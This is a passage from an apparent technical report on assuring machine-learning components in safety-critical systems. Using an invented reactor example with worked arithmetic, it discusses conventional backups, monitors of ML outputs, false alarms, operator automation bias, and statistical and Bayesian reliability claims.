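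The backup only has to keep the system safe, not match the ML controller's performance, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify by established methods. They also have to verify the monitor, the switch and the sensors these rely on, and show that the ML controller cannot block the transfer of control to the backup. They then need very little evidence about the ML controller, apart from how fast it can drive the plant towards an unsafe state.

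That speed determines when the switch has to occur. The figures in this example are invented. The ML controller can raise the coolant temperature by at most 4 °C per second. After the reading crosses the switching temperature, the backup takes 4 seconds to start reducing power because of delays in the sensor, logic and control rods. The rise then slows steadily to zero over another 5 seconds, averaging 2 °C per second. The thermometer may also read 4 °C too low.

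| Contribution | Calculation | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rise before the backup acts | 4 °C/s × 4 s | 16 °C |
| Rise while the backup takes effect | 2 °C/s × 5 s | 10 °C |
| Sensor error | | 4 °C |
| Total | | 30 °C |

The switch to the backup has to occur at 570 °C or below to keep the coolant under 600 °C. If the owner set it at 590 °C, the temperature could reach 620 °C even though every part worked as designed. At a true temperature of 585 °C and rising at full speed, the reactor is still in the safe region, but the backup can no longer keep it there. The switching rule therefore has to keep the reactor within the part of the safe region from which the backup can still recover.

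The earlier the switch, the less the ML controller can be used. If the temperature could rise by 8 °C per second, the same calculation would give a margin of 56 °C and a switch at 544 °C. This is below the normal temperature of 555 °C, so the backup would always be in control and the ML controller would be useless. The owner could install a faster backup or add a guard that limits how quickly the ML controller may withdraw the control rods. If the guard limited the rise to 4 °C per second, the switching temperature could return to 570 °C.

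A rule that uses the measured rate of rise could allow a later switch when the temperature is rising slowly. However, the ML controller might speed up the rise during the 4 seconds before the backup acts, so the rule has to assume the fastest rise possible in that time. This includes the effect of any simultaneous plant fault, such as a slowing pump, that would make the temperature rise faster. The calculation depends on this worst-case rate, which an engineer has to justify from the physics of the plant.

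### What the backup falls back on

The backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state, or at least to a safer way of operating. ONR's 2021 study describes recovery strategies as very specific to the application. They include relying on other sensors, accepting reduced performance, and moving to a position of minimum risk. The pond robot can stop its propellers and a train can halt, but an aircraft needs a backup that keeps it flying, so the backup must be assured over a much longer period.

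Stopping can also create risks. For example, every shutdown places demands on the reactor's cooling equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby add that completing a shutdown can be complex and involve expert operators as well as automatic equipment. The owner has to account for these consequences when setting the switching rule, since a very cautious monitor would cause more shutdowns.

Some ML components have no conventional system that could take over their job. Adelard considers this the usual case and so expects most handovers to go to a person. An operator could not reliably understand the situation and act within the 4 seconds of the example, so if the plant has no automatic route to a safe state, the system has to leave much wider margins.

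### An ML trip beside a conventional trip

In the blocked-channel design, by contrast, the ML function and the temperature trip work in parallel, and either can shut the reactor down. If the ML function misses a blockage, the temperature trip still acts at its own limit, provided that the ML function cannot interfere with it. The plant is then at least as well protected as it was without ML, leaving aside the ML function's influence on the operator.

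The other possible error is a false alarm. If the ML function checks the core once a second, it makes about 31.5 million checks a year. A false alarm on one check in ten million would shut the reactor down about three times a year, while real blockages occur once in ten years. This is why Adelard's route map says an ML trip needs some assurance even when a conventional system backs it up. Engineers could filter out isolated errors by requiring the alarm to persist for several checks, but this would delay every genuine shutdown and wouldn't help with a pump changeover that resembles a blockage for a whole minute.

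An owner could also reduce false alarms by requiring both trips to agree before the reactor shuts down. This would be a serious mistake, because if the ML trip missed a blockage, the conventional trip could not shut the reactor down alone. A silent ML failure is tolerable only if either trip can shut the reactor down by itself.

Anderson and Dennis use the "either" rule in a second design for the pond robot. An ML image classifier and a conventional ultrasonic or laser sensor both look for obstacles, and if either detects one, a separate control system steers the robot away. That system follows explicit rules, so engineers can prove properties of its behaviour by model checking, which explores the possible states of a program. A timer can trigger a complete stop if the robot does not avoid the obstacle in time. The safety claim rests on the conventional sensor and the rules, not on the classifier.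 Anderson and Dennis consider this design feasible only in the medium term, because the available verification tools are academic software and not mature enough for a nuclear site.

Under the "either" rule, the ML trip does little harm when it fails. But the owner needs it to catch blockages that the temperature trip misses, and no arrangement of conventional equipment can provide evidence that it catches them.

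### When ML may take over from a conventional system

ONR's 2021 study also mentions the inverse arrangement, in which an ML component that has learned a difficult task, such as a dangerous aircraft manoeuvre, is allowed to take over from conventional operation. This is appealing because the conventional system may have no good response to a rare emergency.

This greatly increases what the owner has to prove, because a complex part may take control from a system that is working correctly, whereas in Simplex a simple rule takes control from the complex part. For example, if an ML component wrongly concluded that the reactor's normal flow controller had failed, it might take over and reduce the flow to a healthy core. A conventional rule could allow takeovers only when the normal controller has demonstrably lost control, and the temperature trip could stay outside the ML component's authority.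 The study notes that such designs may lead to nested monitors, with an ML monitor watching a conventional monitor that watches an ML-based sensor. Each extra part can introduce new failures and adds work to the safety case.

### If a simple monitor could find the right answer

Owners use ML where no conventional program can work out every correct output, so these conventional monitors are unlikely to be able to either, as Adelard accepts.

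A monitor often does not need to compute the correct output. The fuel-saving controller has to find the best of thousands of power settings, while its monitor only has to check whether the chosen one keeps the coolant below a limit. Where there is enough time, conventional software can check a proposal before anyone uses it, for example by running a planned sequence of actions in a simulation of the plant. Adelard observes that such checks can justify using an ML component with a very high failure rate. A component that proposes 100 designs, 99 of them useless, still helps if the check reliably identifies the good one.

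This reply works only where it is easier to check that an output is safe than that it is correct. Neither check is easier for the blocked-channel function, because a monitor that could confirm "no blockage" would itself be a blockage detector. The temperature trip avoids this problem by responding to high temperature, which a blockage would produce, regardless of the cause. It therefore acts later than a good detector would, and the owner has to show that it still acts before the fuel is damaged.

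The same difficulty is more severe for perception. Bloomfield and Rushby divide an autonomous system into a part that builds a model of its surroundings and a part that chooses actions. Conventional software can often check the actions, for instance by calculating whether a car will stop before it reaches a pedestrian, but this check can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the model. An unmanned aircraft that only has to stay inside a fixed area is much easier to guard, because conventional navigation equipment can determine its position and conventional guidance can turn it back.

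The fatal collision between an Uber test car and a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018 illustrates the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby, drawing on the accident investigation, report that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. The laser sensor then alternated between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the software never established where she was heading. The car's method of combining sensor data was particularly poor. Developers now have better methods, but according to Bloomfield and Rushby nobody knows how to assure those either.

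### Layers of checking for perception

Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an architecture from nuclear practice. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe envelope, and a shutdown system acts if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to support the full safety claim. The limitation system reduces the frequency of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

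In a self-driving car, one ML system would drive, a second, deliberately different ML system would focus on safety, and a conventional emergency system would brake. If the driving system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency system would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. The safety-focused system would also treat the box as an obstruction, but could change lanes earlier. Its perception does not need strong assurance, because the overall case relies on it only to keep emergency braking acceptably rare.

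Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures, which differ mainly in where the checks get their information:

| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ML perception and ML actions alone | No | Nothing catches an error |
| Conventional check on actions, using the same model of the surroundings | No | An object missing from the model is also missing from the check |
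| The same check with its own, different ML perception | No | Neither model of the surroundings is assured |
| Two different ML perception systems feeding one model | Weakly | Both may fail on the same difficult scene |
| Conventional backup with its own sensing, added to the ML parts | Yes, for the hazards it covers | Late and abrupt interventions |
| Several such backups, each for one kind of driving | Yes, if the part that selects the backup is also assured | Choosing the wrong backup |

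Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a way to make perception more dependable. The system would use its model of the surroundings to predict the next sensor readings, and treat a large discrepancy as a sign that something is wrong. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the sensor data, the system could infer that an undetected lorry is hiding it and slow down. They claim only modest confidence for this part of the design.

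A further layer of checks detects early signs of trouble. If a car should always keep at least one metre away from pedestrians, a violation may cause no harm but shows that something is not working as intended. Frequent violations suggest a dirty or faulty sensor if they come from one car, or a fault in the design or the safety case if they occur across the fleet.

The arrangement depends on the conventional backup, and one simple backup may not be enough for a car. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking gave some protection when a car approached another from behind, but none when the two cars met side-on at a junction. Some of these braking systems use ML for perception, so they would not qualify as conventional backups. Several specialised backups might cover more situations, but an assured detector would have to choose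 between them. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task looks simple enough that a detector without AI is conceivable, but they do not claim to have built one.

The driving system also has to allow for the backup's behaviour, because a safe manoeuvre can still trigger the emergency brakes. It sometimes has to choose a less efficient route through traffic to avoid this. There are also hazards that involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services, and a backup that only brakes could make such an obstruction worse.

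## Detecting wrong outputs with learned monitors and human operators

Conventional software cannot confirm that a "no blockage" output is right, but the owner can have a learned monitor or the operator check it. The owner can then claim only that the check catches a measured share of wrong outputs under stated conditions, with a known false-alarm rate.

Adelard uses the term "health monitor" for a monitor that examines the model's internal state for signs of uncertainty. Such a monitor is nearly always part of the ML component or dependent on its outputs, so many of the difficulties of assuring the component also apply to the monitor.

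### Four warning signals

The simplest signal is a confidence score. A classifier computes a number for each possible answer, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into positive values that add up to one, the largest of which is usually taken as the confidence score. If the blocked-channel function gives 0.97 to "no blockage" and 0.03 to "blockage", its confidence is 0.97, and a monitor might raise an alarm whenever the score drops below 0.9. Outputs with a score of 0.97 are not guaranteed to be right 97% of the time, and Adelard warns against treating such scores as probabilities or using them in reliability calculations.

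An out-of-distribution detector checks for inputs that differ from the training data. Many detectors measure how far a new input's features (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer) lie from those of the training examples. For example, if all the training data were recorded at full power, a blockage during start-up might produce features far from those of any training example. The method fails if none of the features the model has learned change with power, and it does not guarantee detection even if some do.

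Developers can also train an ensemble, which is several models for the same task, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If four models output "no blockage" and a fifth outputs "blockage", an operator should look at the instruments. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all five may have learned the same wrong pattern from the same recordings. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that the uncertainty measured by this disagreement shrinks as developers collect more ordinary data, even though unfamiliar inputs are still possible.

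Conformal prediction is the only one of the four with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers set aside, say, 999 recordings not used in training. For each one they compute a score for how badly the correct answer fits the model's output, such as one minus that answer's softmax value. They take the 990th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, the method keeps every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold. If it keeps both "blockage" and "no blockage", or neither, the monitor raises an alarm. Provided that new inputs arise in the same way as the 999 recordings, on average at least 99% of the sets of kept answers contain the right one, however poor the model is.

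This guarantee is an average over all inputs, almost all of which come from normal operation. The method could leave out "blockage" during every real blockage and still be right more than 99% of the time. Engineers can fix this by calibrating on blockages alone, but a 99% guarantee then needs at least 99 recorded blockages, which would take 990 years to collect at one every ten years. With fewer, the method can meet the guarantee only by including "blockage" in every set, so the alarm would sound constantly. Simulated blockages would solve the shortage, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated blockages, not real ones.

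### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful only if those are the inputs the model gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers had been testing how well monitors detect unfamiliar inputs when they should have been testing how well monitors detect the model's errors. A model can err on inputs much like its training data and be right on inputs that look new.

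They illustrate this with a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. It classified 93.7% of the original test pictures correctly, 80.4% at double the original brightness and 37.9% at four times the original brightness. A detector that rejected every picture at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. It would also accept all the errors on the original pictures, because those pictures are familiar.

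The main experiment paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and used two networks, giving 54 combinations. The unfamiliar sets contained new kinds of object, pictures with changes such as blurring, or pictures altered to fool the network. The researchers knew which pictures were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a detector that identified them perfectly. It missed the smallest share of the network's errors when the unfamiliar sets contained new kinds of object, but even then it missed more than 7% in most combinations.

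Guérin and colleagues also tested real monitors. One accepts an input only if its features lie within the range seen in training. On average it caught 75% of the errors, and about a third of the outputs it rejected were correct. Leaving out the training examples that the network got wrong raised the catch rate to 77% without rejecting noticeably more correct outputs.

A deeper reason for the mismatch is that a network trained to tell cats from dogs has no need to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so an aeroplane may produce ordinary features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, meaning it had a 53.7% chance of ranking a random dog picture as stranger than a random picture from the familiar classes. Guessing would score 0.5. The blocked-channel function likewise only has to separate the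 blockages in its data from normal operation, so it may never learn features that would reveal a different kind of blockage.

When a monitor on a protection function detects an unfamiliar input, it has to trigger an alarm or a shutdown. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) describes a diagnosis method that instead sets unfamiliar data aside. This reduced false alarms and improved diagnosis in every application the paper covers, but the paper warns that it could also discard the signature of a critical fault. Real blockages are rare and therefore likely to look unfamiliar, so a monitor that ignored unfamiliar readings would disable the protection function when the plant needed it.

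### How much monitors catch today

Most recent measurements come from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. Confidence scores and similar signals accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average. Detection improved only slowly as models grew larger. Training a network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures by over ten percentage points.

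In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested how well 20 scores, including their own, directly detect wrong outputs on corrupted and unusual photographs. They measured this by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer gets a better score than a random wrong one. Plain softmax confidence had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85 on the three networks reported in detail, so the wrong answer scored at least as well as the correct one in roughly one pair out of six. On one of these networks, two well-known distance methods had AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.49, no better than guessing.

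Shin and Kim's own method adds to the confidence score a measure of how typical the input is of the category the network chose. This raised the figure from 0.832 to 0.841 on the weakest of the three networks and by less than 0.001 on the strongest. They acknowledge that the method cannot detect an error when the input truly resembles the wrong category. A pump changeover that looks exactly like a blockage would be such a case, as would the reverse.

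Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, set separate thresholds for unfamiliarity and confidence and accept an output only if it passes both. They found that combining the two signals brought notable gains when the unfamiliar inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginal gains when they were similar. An owner would probably detect the very different inputs anyway, for instance with a range check on the sensors.

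Photographs are a poor substitute for plant sensors, which give fewer and physically related readings. The evidence from sensor data is thinner and mixed:

- *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for power-grid protection, tests the fault detectors themselves and not monitors of them. On two familiar grids, the selected models missed about 19 to 26% of the time windows that contained a fault. On some unfamiliar grids they missed almost none, but only because they reported a fault in nearly every window.
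- *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) covers a space launcher. Its detector found every artificial unfamiliar case with at most 1% false positives. The paper cautions that real cases may resemble normal data more closely.
- *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025) deals with falsified signals in a nuclear reactor. It reports 93% accuracy on the falsified data and under 1% false positives on normal data.

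The owner of the invented reactor cannot work out from these results how many missed blockages a monitor would catch. Engineers would have to test the chosen monitor with the chosen model. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. Suppose the ML function misses 100 of 1,000 test blockages and the monitor catches 60 of those in time. If all missed blockages are equally harmful, the safety gain is 60 and the residual hazard is 40. Engineers can weight both by severity, since missing a pedestrian in the road matters more than missing one on the pavement. The results hold only for the tested model and for conditions that the test data represent.

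### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose the monitor checks the ML output once a minute and shuts the reactor down whenever it raises an alarm. Ten years contain about 5.3 million minutes. With one false alarm per 100,000 checks:

5,300,000 / 100,000 = 53 needless shutdowns

Over the same ten years the owner expects one real blockage. Even if the monitor catches it, 53 of the 54 shutdowns are needless. Reducing the needless shutdowns to one in ten years would require a false-alarm rate of one in 5.3 million checks, about 50,000 times lower than the 1% allowed in the launcher study. The ImageNet threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs would produce 72 alarms a day and still let through more than half of the unfamiliar inputs.

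The calculation gives an average, but false alarms tend to cluster because readings a minute apart are similar. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026), four detectors gave false trips in only 0.12 to 0.16% of time windows after a fault had cleared. But each simulated episode contained several hundred overlapping windows, and 11 to 19% of episodes had at least one false trip after clearing, compared with about 0.1% or less before the fault. The paper links the difference to electrical disturbances that linger after the fault. A reactor monitor might likewise give no false alarms for months and then give them repeatedly during every restart, so the owner needs separate figures for each operating condition.

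Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more wrong outputs. They can also send the alarm to the operator instead of the shutdown system. A control room could handle 53 false alarms in ten years, or about five a year. At one false alarm per 1,000 checks, however, there would be about 1.4 a day, and only about one alarm in 5,300 would be real. Adelard notes that operators may come to ignore a sensor with many false positives, even when an alarm is genuine. Sending alarms to the operator makes false alarms less disruptive, but the protection then depends on how the operator responds.

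### The operator as a layer

Adelard distinguishes three degrees of human oversight, in which a person commands each task, approves the key decisions, or supervises and intervenes when necessary. It considers approval the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses of AI. For a shutdown function, approval has the same drawback as requiring two trips to agree, because an operator who hesitates can block a correct shutdown. But if the ML function can act alone, the operator can't filter out its false alarms.

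An operator needs enough time to catch a missed blockage. Suppose the fuel is damaged three minutes after the first small rise in temperature. If the operator needs 60 seconds to notice the rise, 60 to check other instruments and 20 to act, 40 seconds remain. A display that reads "no blockage" can use up this margin by giving the operator a reason to wait. Adelard separates detecting an error from explaining it and from controlling its effects. Here, the operator should be able to shut the reactor down before looking for the cause.

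The operator also needs information that does not come from the ML component, such as a reading from a separate thermometer in the affected channel. A screen that summarises the plant with the same model would not help, nor would a second display fed by the same faulty sensor. Adelard adds that operators should, in a sense, be able to do the ML component's task themselves with conventional tools. This is hard if the owner chose ML because the pattern spans dozens of sensors and no person can see it in time, and harder still if the owner introduced ML to employ less experienced operators.

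### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments show that people can miss an automated system's errors even when they have correct independent information. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task. All of them could see accurate gauges, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those without it. Students also followed wrong recommendations from the aid that the gauges contradicted. This tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias.

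Students are not trained operators, but a later experiment found a similar effect in professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the X-rays were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
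|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The experiment compares good advice with bad advice, but doesn't compare either with no advice. Rating an X-ray also differs from watching a reactor, where a wrong output may come only once in several years and the operator has seen the system be right thousands of times. I expect this to make over-reliance worse, if anything.

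Adelard lists several causes of over-reliance. People may assume that the system works equally well on all inputs, or that it has taken account of everything they can see. They may doubt their own ability at a complex task. They may also trust the system because it handled easy cases well, or because it used to perform well, even if it has since got worse, for example through sensor drift.

Long use of an ML function may also weaken the operator's skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these patients before their centres introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Keeping skills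 up is harder for reactor operators because blockages are too rare to give them practice, so they would need regular simulator sessions in which the ML function fails.

People often suggest using explanations to help judge an output. For example, the ML function could highlight the sensors that contributed most to "no blockage". Adelard thinks an explanation is appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it, and finds that current methods do not achieve this. A model's behaviour comes from patterns in data, not from an understanding of coolant and fuel that could provide a reason. A small decision tree is an exception. For other models, a plausible but incorrect explanation could make a wrong output more convincing.

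### Giving the operator a failure probability

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people fail at a defined task. An analyst divides the task into steps, such as noticing the temperature rise, recognising a blockage and pressing the shutdown button. The analyst assigns each step a basic error probability from published tables, simulator records or expert judgement, then adjusts each probability for conditions such as time pressure, training and display design, and for the chance that a colleague corrects the mistake.

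The last adjustment is for dependence, where one failure makes another more likely. The best-known method, THERP, comes from a 1983 handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the American nuclear regulator. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability of a second failure after a first. The formulas cover successive human actions, so applying them to an operator who relies on an ML output extends the method.

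Suppose the operator, working without ML, would fail to respond in time to a fraction N = 5% of the blockages that the temperature trip misses. Suppose also that the ML function misses 20% of the same blockages. The plant meets its target only if both fail on fewer than 10% of them.

| Dependence on the ML output | Operator's failure probability after an ML miss | Result | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
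| None | N | 5% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 52.5% | 10.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20.0% |

With high dependence, the plant does not meet its target, although the operator alone would have met it with a 5% failure rate. Adding an ML function that catches four out of five blockages has made the protection worse, because the operator now overlooks half of the blockages that the function misses.

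The result therefore depends on which level of dependence is chosen, and the experiments give only a rough guide to that choice. In the flight task, the students missed 3% of events without the aid and 41% when the aid failed to report them. By the THERP formulas, an error probability of 3% rises to 17% with moderate dependence and to 52% with high dependence, so the students fell between the two. To claim low dependence for reactor operators, an owner would need evidence from simulator trials that use the actual displays and include blockages that the ML function misses. If the function works correctly in nearly every trial, the operators' average score will look good but will be little evidence of how well they detect the blockages it misses.

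The owner can also reduce the dependence through design. Operators could read the channel temperatures and record their own judgement before the ML output appears, or the display could show the output only when the function orders a shutdown. The three-minute limit may not leave time to read the instruments first. Hiding "no blockage" only partly helps, because an operator who knows that the function is running may take the absence of an output as a sign that all is well.

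## Showing how reliable one ML component is, and keeping the claim valid

The dependence calculation assumed that the ML function misses 20% of the blockages that the temperature trip misses. To replace this assumption with evidence, the owner has to estimate the function's pfd and show that the estimate still applies years later. Adelard's route map leaves failure frequency out of its risk table because this frequency may be hard to determine for ML and may change with further training. The statistics needed for an estimate are simple, but the conditions under which they apply are much harder to meet.

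### Why benchmark accuracy is not a pfd

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a model gets right, while a pfd is the probability that the function fails on a demand. Suppose a test set holds 10,000 recordings, and the 100 that show a blockage are the demands. If the function misses 40 blockages and raises no false alarms, its accuracy is 99.6%, but it fails on 40% of demands.

Recall, the share of real cases that a classifier detects, is closer to what the owner needs. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses it as safety evidence for a component that detects cones. The component found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. Because the sample is large, the paper's formula assigns less than 0.1% to uncertainty. The paper therefore adds more by hand, for example to allow for doubts about the quality of the data set. How much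 to add is a matter of judgement, since the size of a sample doesn't show how far it differs from real use.

One such difference is in the mix of demands. Suppose the function misses 1% of blockages at full power and 50% of those during start-up. Start-up accounts for 5% of the blockages in the test set but 20% of those in the plant:

Test set: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.035

Plant: 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.108

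The overall test result is too low by a factor of three, although every individual result is correct. The tests have to follow the operational profile, which is how often each kind of demand occurs in real use, or engineers have to reweight the results to match it. The profile's frequencies for rare demands are estimates.

Developers often split one data set into a training part and a test part. Adelard accepts such a test as evidence that the model fits the data, but not that it will work in service, because both parts share any systematic deficiency. In one of its examples, a medical classifier learns to recognise the name of the hospital on an image, because most of the positive cases came from that hospital. This mistake would also raise the classifier's score on test images from the same hospitals.

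The labels also have to be right. If the people who label the recordings overlook the faintest 2% of blockages, those blockages are not counted as demands, and a function that misses all of them can still have a perfect score.

Data from real operation can also be hard to label, because once a safety system intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this problem for a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned action or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, that does not prove braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done, and the result depends on their model of the traffic. Similarly, after an early shutdown, nobody can observe whether the fuel would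 have overheated.

Salako and Muhammad give the example of an invented log of 50,000 decisions, in which the monitor intervened needlessly twice and missed two needed interventions. Only the decisions that called for an intervention were demands. If there were 100 of these, the monitor missed 2% of them, even though it made only four errors in 50,000 decisions. They also find that a log that records failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

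Benchmarks also have their own definitions of a correct answer. In object detection, the usual score is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover. ONR's 2021 study shows that a box 41% too large in both dimensions and a box displaced by 18% in both directions each score 0.5. A car passing a pedestrian may cope well with the oversized box but badly with the displaced one.

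Finally, repeated views of one event are not independent tests. The same study examined programs that track pedestrians through video. In the test videos, a person appears in about 240 frames on average. The most accurate of four trackers missed about 24% of individual appearances. If those misses were independent, practically nobody would go untracked for more than 80% of their time in view, but this happened to 22% of the people. This suggests that a program that misses a person in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

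An owner could cut ten recorded blockages into 299 clips and count each clip as a test. If the component succeeds or fails on all the clips from a blockage together, there are only ten independent tests. Ten successes support a claim that the pfd is at most 0.26 at 95% confidence, whereas 299 independent successes would support a claim of at most 0.01.

### How many tests without a failure

Those figures come from a short derivation. Suppose the function's pfd is p, and engineers draw independent tests from the operational profile. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For 95% confidence that the pfd is at most p, the owner needs enough tests that a function with exactly that pfd would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

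(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed pfd | Tests without a failure | Years to collect them at one blockage every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 290 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2,990 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 29,950 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 299,560 |

The number of failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the claimed pfd. The 95% describes the test procedure, which a function with a worse pfd would fail at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular function meets the claim.

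If the owner allows one failure, a claim of 0.001 needs about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995. Before testing starts, the owner has to decide how many failures to allow. If a test fails and the developers retrain the model to correct it, the test count for the new model starts again from zero.

The blocked-channel design needs only a modest pfd from its ML function, and 29 tests would support a pfd of 0.1. But all 29 would have to be blockages that the temperature trip misses, and such a blockage is expected at the plant only once in 10,000 years. The tests therefore have to come from an experimental rig or a simulator.

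Evidence about false alarms accumulates much faster than evidence about missed blockages. The owner can run the function with its output disconnected and record what it would have done. A year of this gives 31.5 million checks of normal operation, but a blockage occurs on average only once in ten years. The checks show how the function behaves during ordinary pump changeovers and restarts. They are not independent, so they don't support a claimed false-alarm rate of one in ten million for conditions that did not occur that year.

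### Conservative Bayesian inference

The test count is the same however carefully the function was developed. Bayesian inference can take that care into account. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely each possible pfd is before testing. Each test result then shifts weight towards the pfd values under which that result was most likely. The usual objection is that nobody can justify a complete distribution for an unknown pfd, and that a prior chosen for convenience may produce the answer the assessor wants.

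In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, instead of specifying a full prior distribution. The method then considers every prior consistent with those statements and uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gave an early version of this method.

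Suppose the development records make an assessor 80% confident that the blocked-channel function has a pfd of 0.001 or less. The assessor has no view on where in that range the pfd lies, or on how high it is if it exceeds 0.001. The owner wants to claim a pfd of at most 0.01.

The worst prior puts the whole 80% at exactly 0.001. A function with a lower pfd would pass the tests more easily, so successes would count more strongly in its favour. The other 20% sits just above 0.01. There the claim is false, but only barely, so the function has the best possible chance of passing the tests anyway. After 100 tests without a failure, the weights are:

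Claim true: 0.8 × 0.999<sup>100</sup> = 0.724

Claim false: 0.2 × 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.073

Confidence in the claim: 0.724 / (0.724 + 0.073) = 0.91

The confidence rises from 80% before testing to 91% after 100 tests, 95% after 173 and 98% after 299. No other prior that fits the assessor's belief gives lower confidence after the same tests.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on the initial confidence. With 90% initial confidence, the owner reaches 95% after 83 tests. With 50%, it takes 326, which is more than the 299 in the earlier table because the calculation now includes the assessor's doubts as well as the test results. According to ONR's study, the approach is consistent with the regulator's principles, which allow a review of comparable precedents when reliability data are unavailable. But a first ML shutdown function has no such precedents. If the 80% initial confidence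 rests only on a well-documented training process, a sceptical regulator could reasonably replace it with 50%, and the prior would then save no testing.

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in 2020. Salako and Muhammad review this line of work, which includes cases where road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the desired reliability. It also includes a scheme for staged deployment, in which starting with a small fleet limits the early risk, and safe driving builds confidence in a larger one. Salako and Muhammad also extend the method to classifiers with two kinds of error. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), they calculate the worst-case probability that software will run without failure, which is often more useful to an operator than a bound on the pfd.

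The calculation above takes the worst case only over the choice of prior. It still assumes that the tests are independent and that there is one fixed pfd. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) address the independence assumption by applying the same conservative approach to the model of how failures occur.

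Popov (2026), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues against the second. A car's chance of an accident per mile changes with road conditions, and a calculation with a single unknown rate cannot represent this. Popov shows with constructed examples that such calculations, including conservative ones, can be optimistic. In a model that separates the conditions, accident-free driving can even make the prediction more pessimistic than the prior. For the blocked channel, the remedy is to keep separate test counts for full power, reduced power and start-up. This multiplies the number of tests if each condition needs its own strong claim.

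### Doubt about the claim itself

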